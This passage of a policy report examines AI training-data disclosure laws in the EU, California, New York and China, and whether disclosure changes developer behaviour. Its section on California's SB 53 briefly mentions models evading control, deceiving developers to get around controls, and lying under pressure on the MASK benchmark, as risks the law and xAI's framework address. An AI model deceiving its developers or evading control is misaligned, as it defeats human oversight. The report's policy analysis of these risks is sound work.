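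The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that they were titled "Simple request for information" but were less simple than the title suggests. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that more than 30 companies had to explain how they comply with EU copyright rules, including developers that had published no summary or had ignored informal questions. Some developers of the most advanced models also had to describe their security, the access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model's use after release. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, did not name the companies. If a company does not answer, the Commission can send a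 second request and then fine it.

In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent safety incidents. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) lists the questions, including how many incidents there were, where they affected the EU, and what the companies changed afterwards. By early December the Commission had not announced any fine or any finding that a summary broke the law.

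The approach of enforcement probably led developers to publish summaries. The largest developers had published none for months after the duty began, and many summaries appeared around the time that fines became possible. Coverage has not clearly improved since. In August the lab had found 39 summaries and thought 20 were missing, so about 66% of the models it considered had one. In December it had found 80 and thought 46 were missing, or about 63% coverage. The lab was tracking more models by then, so the percentages are only roughly comparable, but they are no evidence that the August requests had led developers to publish the missing summaries.

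The Office's oversight also has limits that more letters would not remove. The Office can verify that a developer filled in the template correctly, but the Commission's notice says that it will not check work by work whether specific content went into a model. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, three civil society groups and supporters including the computer scientist Stuart Russell complain that the Act's most demanding duties rest on what developers say about themselves. They urge the EU to build the capacity to verify claims such as how much computing power a developer used. Martino Lena adds that developers still largely decide what counts as safe and when they have tested enough, and wants a public classification that would make those decisions visible. Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the leading companies. These teams would resemble the embedded evaluators at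 Anthropic and OpenAI, but with government backing.

### Too coarse or too revealing

Rights holders objected to the EU's approach before it was finished. Fortune (2025) reported that major copyright groups said the Code's third draft "sets the bar so low as to provide no meaningful assistance" to people enforcing their rights. They have a similar complaint about the template. Scannell, Moore and Keaveny (2025), in *AI models must now set out training-data provenance*, point out that an author still cannot learn whether a developer used her book. A developer must describe how it honours opt-outs, but nobody independent checks that it did. The author must prove the use, and Kochetkov notes that the summary is the author's only routine source of information.

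A case at the EU's highest court shows what can happen to a publisher without proof that its work was used for training. Like Company, a Hungarian publisher, sued Google over the Gemini chatbot in what Kluwer Copyright Blog's *First Reflections on AG Szpunar's Opinion in Like Company* (2026) calls the first generative AI copyright case to reach the court. In November 2026, Advocate General Szpunar advised the court in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) that the questions about training were inadmissible, partly because nothing supported the assumption that Google had trained Gemini on the company's articles. Szpunar discussed training anyway, and the court may disagree with the advice. He was more receptive to the questions about the chatbot's answers, since there was reason to presume that Gemini had used the articles to produce them. Even a properly completed template might not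 have supplied the missing evidence about training, because it would name the publisher's website only if the site were among the top tenth.

Developers worry instead that rivals could learn from a list of sources which ones are worth having. Reuters' *Analysis-EU's new AI rules ignite battle over data transparency* (2024) describes training data as one of the industry's most closely guarded secrets. The case for secrecy is strongest for the exact mix of data, the quality filters and the licensing deals, and the template already leaves these out. It is weaker for the names of crawlers, which normally identify themselves to the websites they visit. A list of domains falls in between, because website owners can often see from their own records that a crawler visited, but competitors cannot see those records.

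A different risk for developers, according to Scannell and colleagues, is that a summary written to comply with EU law could help plaintiffs in the United States, where courts are still deciding when training is fair use. They suggest this might discourage some companies from launching models in the EU. The risk to companies is real, but a rights holder could fairly reply that the summary's stated purpose is to help people enforce their rights.

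### The proposal for an itemised list

The European Parliament sided with the rights holders on 10 March 2026, calling for developers to provide an itemised list of the copyrighted works they train on (Euronews, *EU Parliament votes for ‘permanent’ fix for AI copyright*, 2026). The resolution does not bind the Commission. A complete list would let an author look up her own book, which the template does not let her do.

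For books, such a list is clearly feasible when the developer has the catalogue, as Anthropic did for the pirate libraries. Listing works from the web would be much harder, because copyright protects almost any original text or picture from the moment someone creates it. The list would have to include billions of blog posts, reviews and holiday photographs, most of them with no title and no identifiable owner. Storing it would be inexpensive, since ten billion web addresses at 100 bytes each take up only a terabyte, but working out who owns each work would be expensive. Meta's trouble in identifying one publisher's works suggests that some developers could not produce a reliable list even of professional publications.

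A public list would also show competitors everything in the training data. A search that let only a work's owner check whether the work was included would avoid this. The Commission already recommends a crude version of such a search for domains. Requiring it and extending it to individual works would be a smaller step than publishing every item.

The Commission has not yet chosen. In September it opened a copyright consultation that covers the use of protected content in AI and possible future measures, with responses due by 3 November, according to The Brussels Times' *EU probes copyright dilemmas from AI to live-event piracy in new consultation* (2026).

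## What California and other jurisdictions require

California also requires developers of generative AI, meaning systems that produce content such as text, images, audio and video, to post a summary of their training data on their own websites. The requirement comes from Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013), which took effect on 1 January 2026. California has no template for the summary, no equivalent of the AI Office and no fine specific to this requirement.

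### AB 2013

The law covers many companies besides the well-known ones. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2013* (2024) defines a developer as any person, company, or state or local agency that designs, codes, produces or substantially modifies an AI system for the public. According to Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026), the law has no minimum company size and no general exemption for open models. Fine-tuning counts as a substantial modification if it materially changes what the system does or how well it performs. A small company that adapts Meta's Llama to write legal letters may therefore need to provide a summary of its training data. The duty covers data "used by the developer", which suggests that the company would describe its own legal examples and leave the rest to Meta.

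The summary must cover twelve topics:

1. The sources or owners of the datasets
2. How the datasets serve the system's purpose
3. The number of data points, which can be a general range
4. The types of data points
5. Whether copyright, trademark or patent protects any of the data, or all of it is in the public domain
6. Whether the developer bought or licensed the datasets
7. Whether they include personal information
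8. Whether they include aggregate consumer information, meaning combined data about groups of consumers
9. Whether the developer cleaned or changed the data, and why
10. When the data was collected, and whether collection continues
11. When the developer first used the datasets
12. Whether the developer used synthetic data

Half of these are essentially yes-or-no questions, and most of the answers are obvious for a model trained on much of the web. The law counts testing and validation as training, so a developer's test data belongs in the summary too.

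AB 2013 requires developers to publish training data documentation before each new release or substantial modification, and this applies to systems released since 1 January 2022. The European template lets developers leave gaps for older models if they explain them, but AB 2013 does not. A developer that did not record when it first used a dataset therefore has to estimate the date or risk breaking the law.

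The law exempts systems whose only purpose is security and integrity, systems whose only purpose is operating aircraft, and defence systems available only to a federal entity. It does not exempt trade secrets, so developers have to rely on the words "high-level summary" to protect them. That wording was a concession to developers. According to Shen and colleagues, an early draft required "a description" of the data, and legislators changed this after opponents complained about trade secrets and vague definitions. Later amendments allowed ranges for the number of data points and narrowed the law from AI in general to generative AI.

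That last change left out some of the people the bill's supporters had in mind. The California Labor Federation had backed the bill because employers might use AI to hire and assess workers. A program that only scores job applicants doesn't generate text or images, so its developer probably doesn't have to provide them with a summary.

AB 2013 also does not name an enforcer or a penalty. A state Assembly committee expected it to be enforced through California's Unfair Competition Law, according to Popular AI. Under that law, public prosecutors can seek a penalty of up to $2,500 per violation. Private plaintiffs can sue only if they have lost money or property, and they cannot collect the penalty.

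A developer's potential fine depends on how courts count violations. If a missing summary counts as one violation, the fine would be small for a large developer. But courts can count many more. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld a penalty of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh, at $1,250 for each of roughly 240,000 violations. Nobody knows yet how many violations a court would find in a vague summary that a million people could have read.

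As of January 2026, California's Attorney General had neither issued guidance on AB 2013 nor begun enforcing it, according to *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026). The state's Justice Department had already asked for money to monitor and enforce the law. xAI's constitutional challenge has not suspended it.

### The summaries from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI

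OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* is under 300 words long and covers all of the company's systems at once. Anthropic's is longer and goes through the topics in order. The table draws on OpenAI's own text and, for Anthropic, on two readings of its summary: Goodwin's *California’s AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026) and a critical one by Johnston, in *Why is Anthropic’s training data disclosure AI-generated?*

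| Topic | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | Public data, partners, users, human trainers | Public web pages, outside suppliers, labelling services, users who opted in |
| Size | "Trillions of tokens" | "Billions of tokens" |
| Types | Text, images, audio, audiovisual content | Text, images, human preferences, safety examples |
| Copyright | Some data may be protected, some is in the public domain | Much the same |
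| Bought or licensed | Has partners that provide data | Has commercial arrangements with suppliers |
| Personal information | May be present; the company takes steps to reduce it | "Incidentally" present in web data; the company uses tools to obscure sensitive data |
| Consumer information | May be present | May be present if it was in the sources |
| Cleaning | Various techniques to improve performance and accuracy | Some detail, including on privacy |
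| Collection period | Since about 2018, and continuing | Refers readers to each model's own documentation |
| First use | 2021 | No date |
| Synthetic data | Yes | Yes |

Neither company names any datasets. OpenAI's summary is most useful to people who use ChatGPT, because they can learn from it that the company trains on their content and that they can opt out. Anthropic discloses that it collects web pages with a general-purpose crawler, which website owners can look for in their traffic records. OpenAI doesn't explain how it collects public data. An author or illustrator can't learn from either summary whether the company used her work, or even which websites it visited.

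The dates are also hard to use. OpenAI says it first used its datasets in 2021, although it released GPT-3 in 2020. The 2021 date presumably applies only to the systems AB 2013 covers, but OpenAI gives that one year for all of them, so a reader cannot tell which data went into which model.

Anthropic's summary refers readers to its system cards for the collection period, but Johnston found no such period in the card for Claude Opus 4.7. He also finds it strange that Anthropic describes its datasets as "billions" of tokens when they are probably thousands of times larger, since Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion. Anthropic says its data may include consumer information if its sources do, which would be true of almost any developer. Johnston also suspects that Claude wrote the summary, mainly because an AI detector flagged it, but that matters less than what is missing.

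Johnston's complaint that Anthropic should have mentioned the pirated books is less certain. AB 2013 applies to systems available to the public, and Anthropic certified in its copyright settlement that it used no LibGen or PiLiMi books in any commercial model. If the certification is accurate, Anthropic could leave those two libraries out of its summary. The summary is too general for readers to check the certification against it.

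xAI posted a summary on 30 December 2025, the day after it sued to block the law, according to PPC Land (2026). xAI called it a high-level disclosure that reveals no trade secrets. It lists broad groups of data, such as public internet data and material from third parties. For the EU, xAI had to use a fixed form. In its summary for Grok 4.5, xAI (2026) ticked the box for more than ten trillion tokens of text and named scientific texts, legal and official documents, social media posts and source code among its contents. The boxes are wide, but a developer that has to tick one can't answer "billions" when it means trillions.

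Shen and colleagues report that Google's statement covers everything from its advertising tools to YouTube and Gemini. They conclude that the summaries from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are all too vague to protect privacy or copyright. It is still unclear whether the summaries are lawful, because nobody has settled how much detail "high-level" requires. Goodwin expects other developers to copy these early examples, so they may become the standard in practice if the state doesn't challenge them.

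### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

Two other state laws deal with catastrophic risk instead of training data. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, also took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, ten times the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk. Most of its duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. In that incident, a model must help with weapons of mass destruction, carry out a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evade control.

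Large developers must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and reduce such risks. They must review it every year and publish any material change, with reasons, within 30 days. When they release a new model, they must also publish a report on its intended uses, the results of their risk assessments and the role of any outside evaluators. They send California's Office of Emergency Services regular, non-public summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

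Under the framework from xAI (2025), the company will accept a model for release if it answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. The model must also lie less than half the time on MASK, a benchmark that tests whether a model lies under pressure. Publishing these limits lets critics object that allowing a 49% rate of lying is too lenient. If xAI released a model that lied 60% of the time, the Attorney General could argue that it had broken its own rule. SB 53 thus provides a standard for judging the developer, but the developer writes that standard, and a company that sets a strict limit takes on more legal risk than one that sets a loose limit.

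Developers must report critical safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The definition of an incident is narrow. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls counts only if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face might therefore not qualify, even though many people would want to know about it.

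SB 53 lets developers redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. They must also keep the unredacted version for five years, so an investigator who doubts a redaction can ask for the original during that time. In its framework, xAI reserves the right to redact and says it may give full versions to vetted testers or government agencies "as necessities dictate".

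SB 53 sets a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation, which only the Attorney General can seek. It also protects certain employees who report catastrophic dangers and requires large developers to give them an anonymous internal reporting channel. These measures could help uncover omissions, since staff may know about a failed test that outsiders wouldn't think to ask for.

New York's RAISE Act will apply from 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it to resemble SB 53, and the amended version has similar rules on frameworks, reports and redactions. Developers must report an incident to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services within 72 hours of determining that it has occurred. Penalties go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A company that operates in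 both states will in practice have to meet New York's shorter deadline.

Neither law would help the engineer whom a hiring program ranked near the bottom. The laws address catastrophic harm, which does not include a biased ranking, and they do not require developers to publish their data sources or log individual decisions.

### Proposals in Washington and London

Members of Congress have proposed more demanding rules on copyright. The Generative AI Copyright Disclosure Act, which Adam Schiff introduced in the House of Representatives in 2024 but Congress did not pass, would have required developers to send the US Copyright Office, at least 30 days before release, a sufficiently detailed summary of the copyrighted works in their training data. The Office would have put the notices in a public database, and the minimum penalty would have been $5,000.

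Under the TRAIN Act, a Senate bill from July 2025, a copyright owner who believed in good faith that a developer had used her work could obtain a subpoena for the relevant training records without first filing a lawsuit. If the developer refused, a court could presume that it had copied the work. This comes close to the membership access that Shen and colleagues describe, but only people with a claim would have it. California legislators have considered a similar right in AB 412.

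A subpoena is useful only if the records exist. Senator Marsha Blackburn's TRUMP AMERICA AI Act addresses this with records of the material used in training and in inference, the stage at which a finished model produces answers. Such records could cover articles that a chatbot looks up for a user as well as those it learned from. AB 2013 and the EU template mostly leave out material that is looked up this way.

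The British government has not imposed a legal duty on developers to disclose their training material. In a March 2026 report, it preferred to develop good practice on this "input transparency" with industry before deciding whether to legislate. It returned to the subject in an August 2026 response, which is a statement of policy and does not bind developers. British authors may be paid even without a duty to disclose. Kochetkov describes a collective licence under development in the UK that would have developers pay through a central organisation. It would be difficult for that organisation to share the money fairly if nobody knew whose work the developers had used.

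### China's rules on training data

China regulates the training data itself. Its Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, require companies that serve the Chinese public to use data from lawful sources and respect intellectual property. During an inspection, a company must explain to the authorities, but not to the public, the source, scale and types of its training data, its rules for labelling, and how its algorithms work. It must also give the authorities the technical help and data they need.

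Under technical guidance for the security assessments that precede many launches, a company should also check by hand at least 4,000 items drawn at random from its training text, and at least 96% of them should be acceptable. This works well for measuring common problems but poorly for finding rare ones. If one item in five million were illegal, roughly the rate of known abuse images in LAION-5B, a sample of 4,000 would have a 0.08% chance of including any.

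Much of what the guidance counts as unacceptable is political. A regulator with access to training data can look for stolen books or abuse images, but it can also check that a company has removed criticism of the government, so who receives a disclosure matters at least as much as how detailed it is. Authors gain little from disclosure rules. Kochetkov coded 40 laws, rulings and guidelines from the EU, the US, the UK, China and international bodies, and found none that created a general duty to tell authors that their works had been used in training and to credit them.

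### Federal pre-emption

US federal law can override these state rules. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and Davis+Gilbert warned that AB 2013 could become a target. But an executive order cannot repeal a state law. That takes an act of Congress, or a court ruling that the state law conflicts with federal law or the Constitution. Popular AI reported on 30 November 2026 that AB 2013 was still in effect. The White House Accord does not override it either, because the accord's commitments are voluntary.

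### The regimes compared

| Regime | Who receives the information | Detail | Retention | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose models | Public, regulators and companies that build on the model | Template for the public, fuller file for regulators | Ten years for companies that sign the Code's transparency chapter | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
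| EU, high-risk systems (from December 2027 at the earliest) | Mainly regulators | Technical file and logs | Ten years for the file, at least six months for logs | The same for large companies |
| California, AB 2013 | Public | Twelve topics at a "high level" | None | Probably $2,500 per violation |
| California, SB 53 | Public and a state office | The developer's own risk framework, test results, incidents | Five years for redacted material | $1 million per violation |
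| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Public and a state office | Similar to SB 53 | Similar to SB 53 | $1 million, then $3 million |
| China, Interim Measures | Regulators | Whatever inspectors ask about sources, scale, types and labelling | No set period for training data | Suspension of the service, and fines under other laws |

AB 2013 is the weakest of these on nearly every count, only partly because its penalty is small. In the EU, a developer that publishes a vague summary must still give the AI Office a fuller account on request. SB 53 lets a company redact a passage but requires it to keep the original. AB 2013 requires no fuller version that anyone could request. If the summary is vague, the Attorney General initially knows no more than the illustrator does and would have to open an investigation to learn more. By then, the developer may have deleted the records, which AB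 2013 does not require it to keep.

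## Whether disclosure changes what developers do

Lawmakers who require developers to describe their training data usually hope that developers will take more care over copyright, privacy and bias once outsiders can see what they do. Weak enforcement, as in California, can prevent this, but even a company that fully complies with a disclosure law may do so without changing how it develops AI.

### From a published summary to changed conduct

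Suppose a developer names its web crawler in its EU training data summary. The owner of a recipe website reads the summary, recognises the crawler in her traffic records and blocks it. If enough owners do the same, the developer loses material it wants and starts paying for licences.

Disclosure works only if the developer publishes accurate information, somebody understands it, that person acts on it, and the developer responds as lawmakers intended. If each step had a 70% chance of succeeding once the step before it had succeeded, all four would succeed only about 24% of the time. Mistral failed at the first step because it did not name its crawler.

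Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil examined 18 transparency policies in their 2007 book *Full Disclosure*. They found, as Shen and colleagues recount, that public disclosure is frequently ineffective or even counterproductive, because the information is poor or companies find loopholes. In their account, a disclosure works when it changes what its users do, and the company responds in a way that serves the policy's goal. The information has to fit into a decision people are already making. A hygiene grade in a restaurant window fits well because customers see it while choosing where to eat.

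Los Angeles County introduced restaurant hygiene grades in 1998, and they became a standard example of successful disclosure. Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie estimated that the grades had cut hospital admissions for foodborne illness by 20%. In 2019, Daniel Ho and two co-authors showed that better data did not support this estimate. The largest salmonella outbreak in California's history had hit the south of the state before grading began, so illness was likely to fall afterwards anyway. Nearby counties that had not changed their grading showed the same apparent effect. A fall in harm after a disclosure rule is therefore weak evidence that the rule worked, unless researchers can compare it with what happened where no such rule applied.

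### Getting companies to publish

Researchers at Stanford, MIT and Princeton run the Foundation Model Transparency Index, the longest record of what AI developers disclose. ("Foundation model" is another term for a general-purpose model.) The researchers check each company against 100 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether it discloses the size of its training data, and the company's score is the number of indicators it satisfies.

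| Edition | Companies | Average score | Highest score | Source of the information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | Researchers searched public material |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | All 14 companies submitted reports |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 | Seven companies submitted reports, and researchers compiled the other six |

*The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* used the same 100 indicators as six months earlier. Most of the 21-point rise in scores came from asking companies for reports, which could include information they had never published. Companies released new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each, according to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025). No law required these disclosures, so a public ranking and a direct request can evidently get companies to publish more.

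The fall in 2025 is harder to interpret. The researchers kept only nine indicators unchanged, wrote 55 new ones and derived the other 36 from old ones, often making them stricter. For example, a company could no longer earn a point for saying that its language model was capable of "text generation". They also scored four companies for the first time: DeepSeek (32), Alibaba (26), xAI (14) and Midjourney (14). Without these four, the 2025 average would have been about 49, so they account for roughly half of the fall.

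Some companies did become more secretive. AI21 Labs disclosed its computing power, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. The share of companies that agreed to submit a report dropped from 74% to 30%, according to the website of Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Mistral's score fell by 37 points and Meta's by 29. Mistral wrote its own report in 2024 but left the researchers to find the information in 2025, which probably explains part of its drop.

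Disclosure about training data has been consistently weak. In *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani et al., 2023), companies satisfied an average of 20% of the indicators on data. In 2025, companies satisfied 31% of the indicators on data acquisition and 15% of those on data properties, such as size and the languages included. The indicators changed too much between the two years for these figures to show a trend. Eight of the 13 companies in 2025 satisfied none of the indicators on data properties. IBM satisfied all of them and was the only company to disclose its sources of licensed data.

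IBM's score shows that a commercial developer can answer these questions. But IBM spent about $10 million on the model, little by the largest developers' standards, and it may have had less to lose by describing it. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all scored near the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid a very low ranking but have little reason to aim for a high one.

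The Index measures disclosure, not conduct. A company that disclosed very low pay for its data workers could earn the same point as one that disclosed generous pay. The latest edition is from December 2025, so the Index cannot yet show whether companies have disclosed more since California's law took effect and the EU gained the power to fine them.

Published information also has to be true, and on American food labels it has not always been. Despite the 1994 tests that found wrong vitamin figures on 48% of products, the Food and Drug Administration obtained only two court injunctions for misleading labelling between 1998 and 2008, according to Shen and colleagues. Federal law allows competitors to sue, but not consumers. The juice company POM Wonderful sued Coca-Cola over its marketing of a pomegranate and blueberry drink. In 2014 the Supreme Court allowed the case to go ahead, but a jury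 found for Coca-Cola in 2016. Meanwhile, the Federal Trade Commission had investigated POM's own health claims.

### New York City's hiring law

Since July 2023, New York City has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to have an independent auditor test the tools for racial and gender bias every year. Employers must post a summary of the results and tell applicants about the tool. The law, Local Law 144, does not forbid using a biased tool. Its drafters expected applicants to avoid employers with bad results, which would push employers and software companies towards fairer tools.

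For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 student investigators acted as job seekers and checked 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers (about 5%) and notices to applicants from 13 (about 3%).

These low rates do not prove that the other employers broke the law. Some may use no automated tool, and others may have sent notices by email. An employer can also decide that its tool falls outside the law, which applies only if the tool's score is the sole factor, outweighs every other factor or overrides other conclusions, including a person's. Two employers using identical software could therefore have different duties, depending on how each describes its hiring process. Outsiders can count the employers that comply but not those that break the law, an uncertainty that Wright and colleagues call "null compliance".

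Employers also have a financial reason to publish nothing. The fine is $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, so one violation fined at the highest rate for a year would cost $547,500. A discrimination lawsuit could cost much more, and a published audit with bad results might help someone bring one. Employers with good results risk less by publishing, which may explain why nearly all the published results looked good.

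Auditors measure bias with an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group. If an employer selects 50% of men and 40% of women, the ratio for women is 0.8. US agencies use a rule of thumb that a ratio below 0.8 suggests possible discrimination. In the reports that Wright and colleagues collected, 96% of the ratios were above 0.8.

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, showed why those ratios can mislead. They collected all 116 audits they could find up to November 2024, and many lacked demographic information about some applicants. Suppose an employer knows the sex of 1,000 men and 1,000 women, and its tool selects 50% of the men and 42% of the women. The reported ratio is 0.84. If another 500 men and 500 women did not state their sex, and the tool selected 50% of those men and 30% of those women, the ratio for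 all 3,000 applicants would be 0.76. That is below the line, but the auditor would have missed it despite doing the arithmetic correctly.

The audits would not have helped the 58-year-old engineer whom a hiring program ranked near the bottom, because the law doesn't cover age. An applicant worried about race or sex discrimination would also have trouble using them. She may need the job too badly to avoid an employer with poor results, and she usually can't compare employers because so few publish audits. Gerchick and colleagues found audits for only about 2% of the 500 largest American companies.

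The city did little to fill the gap. Its Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied on complaints, but applicants who don't know about a tool can't complain about it. In December 2025 New York State's Comptroller published an audit of the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective". The department had found one problem in its review of 32 companies, while the Comptroller's team found 17 possible violations at the same companies, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026).

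Enforcement may now improve. The department has more money and staff, a new research and analytics division, and a commissioner who has made algorithmic decision-making an early priority, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026). More enforcement could produce more audits and notices, but an employer could still lawfully publish a bad result and keep using the tool unless another law, such as federal discrimination law, prohibited that.

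### Whether anyone can use what companies publish

The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argue that mandated disclosure fails in almost every field where lawmakers try it, because each document is too long and technical for most people and there are far too many of them. Shen and colleagues note that American home buyers face 50 different federal disclosure forms, and that these have not stopped predatory lending. In 2008 two researchers at Carnegie Mellon University estimated that an American internet user would need about 200 hours a year to read the privacy policy of every website she visited. Another study tracked people shopping for software online and found that only one or two in 1,000 opened the licence agreement.

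People who use chatbots probably wouldn't treat training data summaries differently. But Ben-Shahar and Schneider focus mostly on ordinary consumers. Their argument is much weaker against a disclosure meant for a bank's purchasing department or a regulator, whose staff can spend a week on a document and ask for help with the difficult parts.

Readers can use only what a disclosure contains. In November 2025 Canada's government published a register of the AI systems that federal institutions use or are developing. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 409 entries, which came from 42 institutions. About 86% of the systems were for government employees rather than the public. Microsoft had supplied 46 of them, a useful fact for anyone worried about the government's dependence on foreign companies.

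The register is much less informative about how officials use these systems. About a quarter of the entries do not specify the data involved, and few explain how staff learn to interpret a system's output or recognise its mistakes. The border agency's Fuzzy Search, for example, helps flag high-risk travellers and goods. It draws on 28 government collections of personal data, more than any other system in the register, but its entry gives almost no information about what officers do with a match. A traveller who is pulled aside can learn that the system exists, but not whether the officer had to follow it or how to challenge it.

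Chinook, a tool that the immigration department has used to process visa applications, does not appear in the register by name. The government may have left it out or listed it under a different description. Das and colleagues could notice its absence only because lawyers and researchers already knew about it. Das and colleagues complain that the register provides "visibility without contestability". They studied the register's text and did not observe the systems in use, so they cannot say whether staff lack training.

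### Seeing a system and governing it

Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford had made a more general version of this argument in *Seeing without Knowing* (2018). They argue that people who call for transparency tend to assume that looking inside a system shows how it works, and that knowing this gives people power over it. Either assumption can be wrong. Someone who reads a program's full code may still be unable to predict what it will do, and the company may have changed the code by the time they finish. A company can also hide an important fact by publishing thousands of unimportant ones.

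Even a reader who understands the system perfectly may have no way to make the company change it. The public then mainly learns from the disclosure that the company can ignore them. Ananny and Crawford also object that transparency makes individuals responsible for oversight, since they must find the information, understand it and act on it. They recommend studying the whole arrangement of people, institutions and software around a system instead of concentrating on what is inside it.

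This is a strong argument against treating publication as sufficient, but a weaker one against disclosure itself, since people without information usually have even less power. Orr similarly criticizes early training data summaries, comparing them to "transparency theater", a phrase from the legal scholar Evelyn Douek. The element Ananny and Crawford find missing is close to what Bovens calls a forum, a body that can ask questions and impose consequences.

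Ordinary people may not need to read disclosures if somebody else does it for them. Shen and colleagues recommend designing disclosure for intermediaries such as journalists, academics, nonprofits and people who bring lawsuits. In American mortgage lending, for example, federal law has required many lenders since 1975 to disclose where they make home loans, and very few borrowers have ever looked at those files. In 1988 the journalist Bill Dedman used them to show that Atlanta's banks made far fewer loans in Black neighbourhoods than in white ones with similar incomes. The city's banks soon committed tens of millions of dollars to lending in the neglected areas, and in 1989 Congress required lenders to report applicants' race and income as well.

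Dedman had records from many lenders in a common format, whereas Gerchick's team had to find New York's hiring audits one by one because the city keeps no central collection. Six researchers spent hundreds of hours on this. Some employers and auditors erased earlier results by posting each new audit at the same web address as the old one, and one report disappeared before the team had saved a proper copy. The team has since published its data and software for later researchers to use. Requiring every audit to be filed in one public database would have saved most of that effort and would cost the city very little.

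The EU's training data summaries also have intermediaries, such as the AI Accountability Lab, which found, compared and graded them. No illustrator would have had time to do that. But an intermediary can't supply facts that a developer left out. The lab could report that developers had not listed the websites they crawled, but not whether an illustrator's website was among them.

### How companies respond

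Companies sometimes respond to a disclosure rule in ways that hurt the people it was meant to help. Since January 2023, American food companies have had to declare sesame as a major allergen. A bakery that makes both sesame and plain buns would need to clean its equipment very carefully to keep sesame out of the plain ones. Several companies instead added a little sesame to products that had never contained it and listed it on the label. This complied with the rule but left people with sesame allergies fewer foods to choose from.

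Shen and colleagues point out that companies face less risk from declaring too much than too little, and AI developers are in the same position. A developer that says its data "may" include copyrighted works and personal information is unlikely to be penalized, even if it could have checked for them and removed them. If every developer says this, the disclosure doesn't help anyone choose between models.

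The same food label also produced one of the clearest successes of disclosure. From January 2006, American companies had to list the amount of trans fat, an artificial fat that raises the risk of heart disease. Many changed their recipes. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention compared blood samples from 2000 and 2009 and found that trans fat levels in white adults had fallen by 58%. Because the researchers measured blood, the result does not depend on the labels being accurate. Even shoppers who never read a label benefited, because companies had changed the food.

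The label was only one reason trans fats declined. New York City and other places restricted them in restaurants during the same years, and news reports had made them unpopular. The labeling rule also allowed a company to write "0 g" if a serving contained less than half a gram, so someone who ate five servings with 0.4 grams each would get two grams from a food labeled as having none.

The closest equivalent in AI is what happened after *Gender Shades*, an audit of programs that guessed a person's gender from a photograph. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini retested the three companies' programs in August 2018, over a year after the first tests, and added programs from Amazon and Kairos. The table gives the error rates for darker-skinned women.

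| Company | First audit | August 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% |

All three companies named in the first audit had released new versions with much lower error rates. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not named, had error rates similar to those of the original three in the first audit. This comparison makes it more likely that publicity caused the improvement, rather than general progress in the technology alone. The evidence isn't conclusive, because nobody knows what Amazon's and Kairos's error rates had been a year earlier. Both audits also used the same photographs, so the companies may have improved more on that test than in ordinary use.

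None of the companies had disclosed these error rates themselves. The case is therefore good evidence that publishing a company's results can change its product, but it provides little evidence about the effect of summaries that a company writes about itself.

### What the successful cases share

In the trans fat, mortgage and *Gender Shades* cases, people could compare companies on the same measure. Grams per serving, loans per neighbourhood and error rates are easy to rank, and a journalist can explain them in a sentence. A training data summary that describes "publicly available data" provides no such measure. The EU's template has fixed fields, but its size ranges are too wide for a useful comparison.

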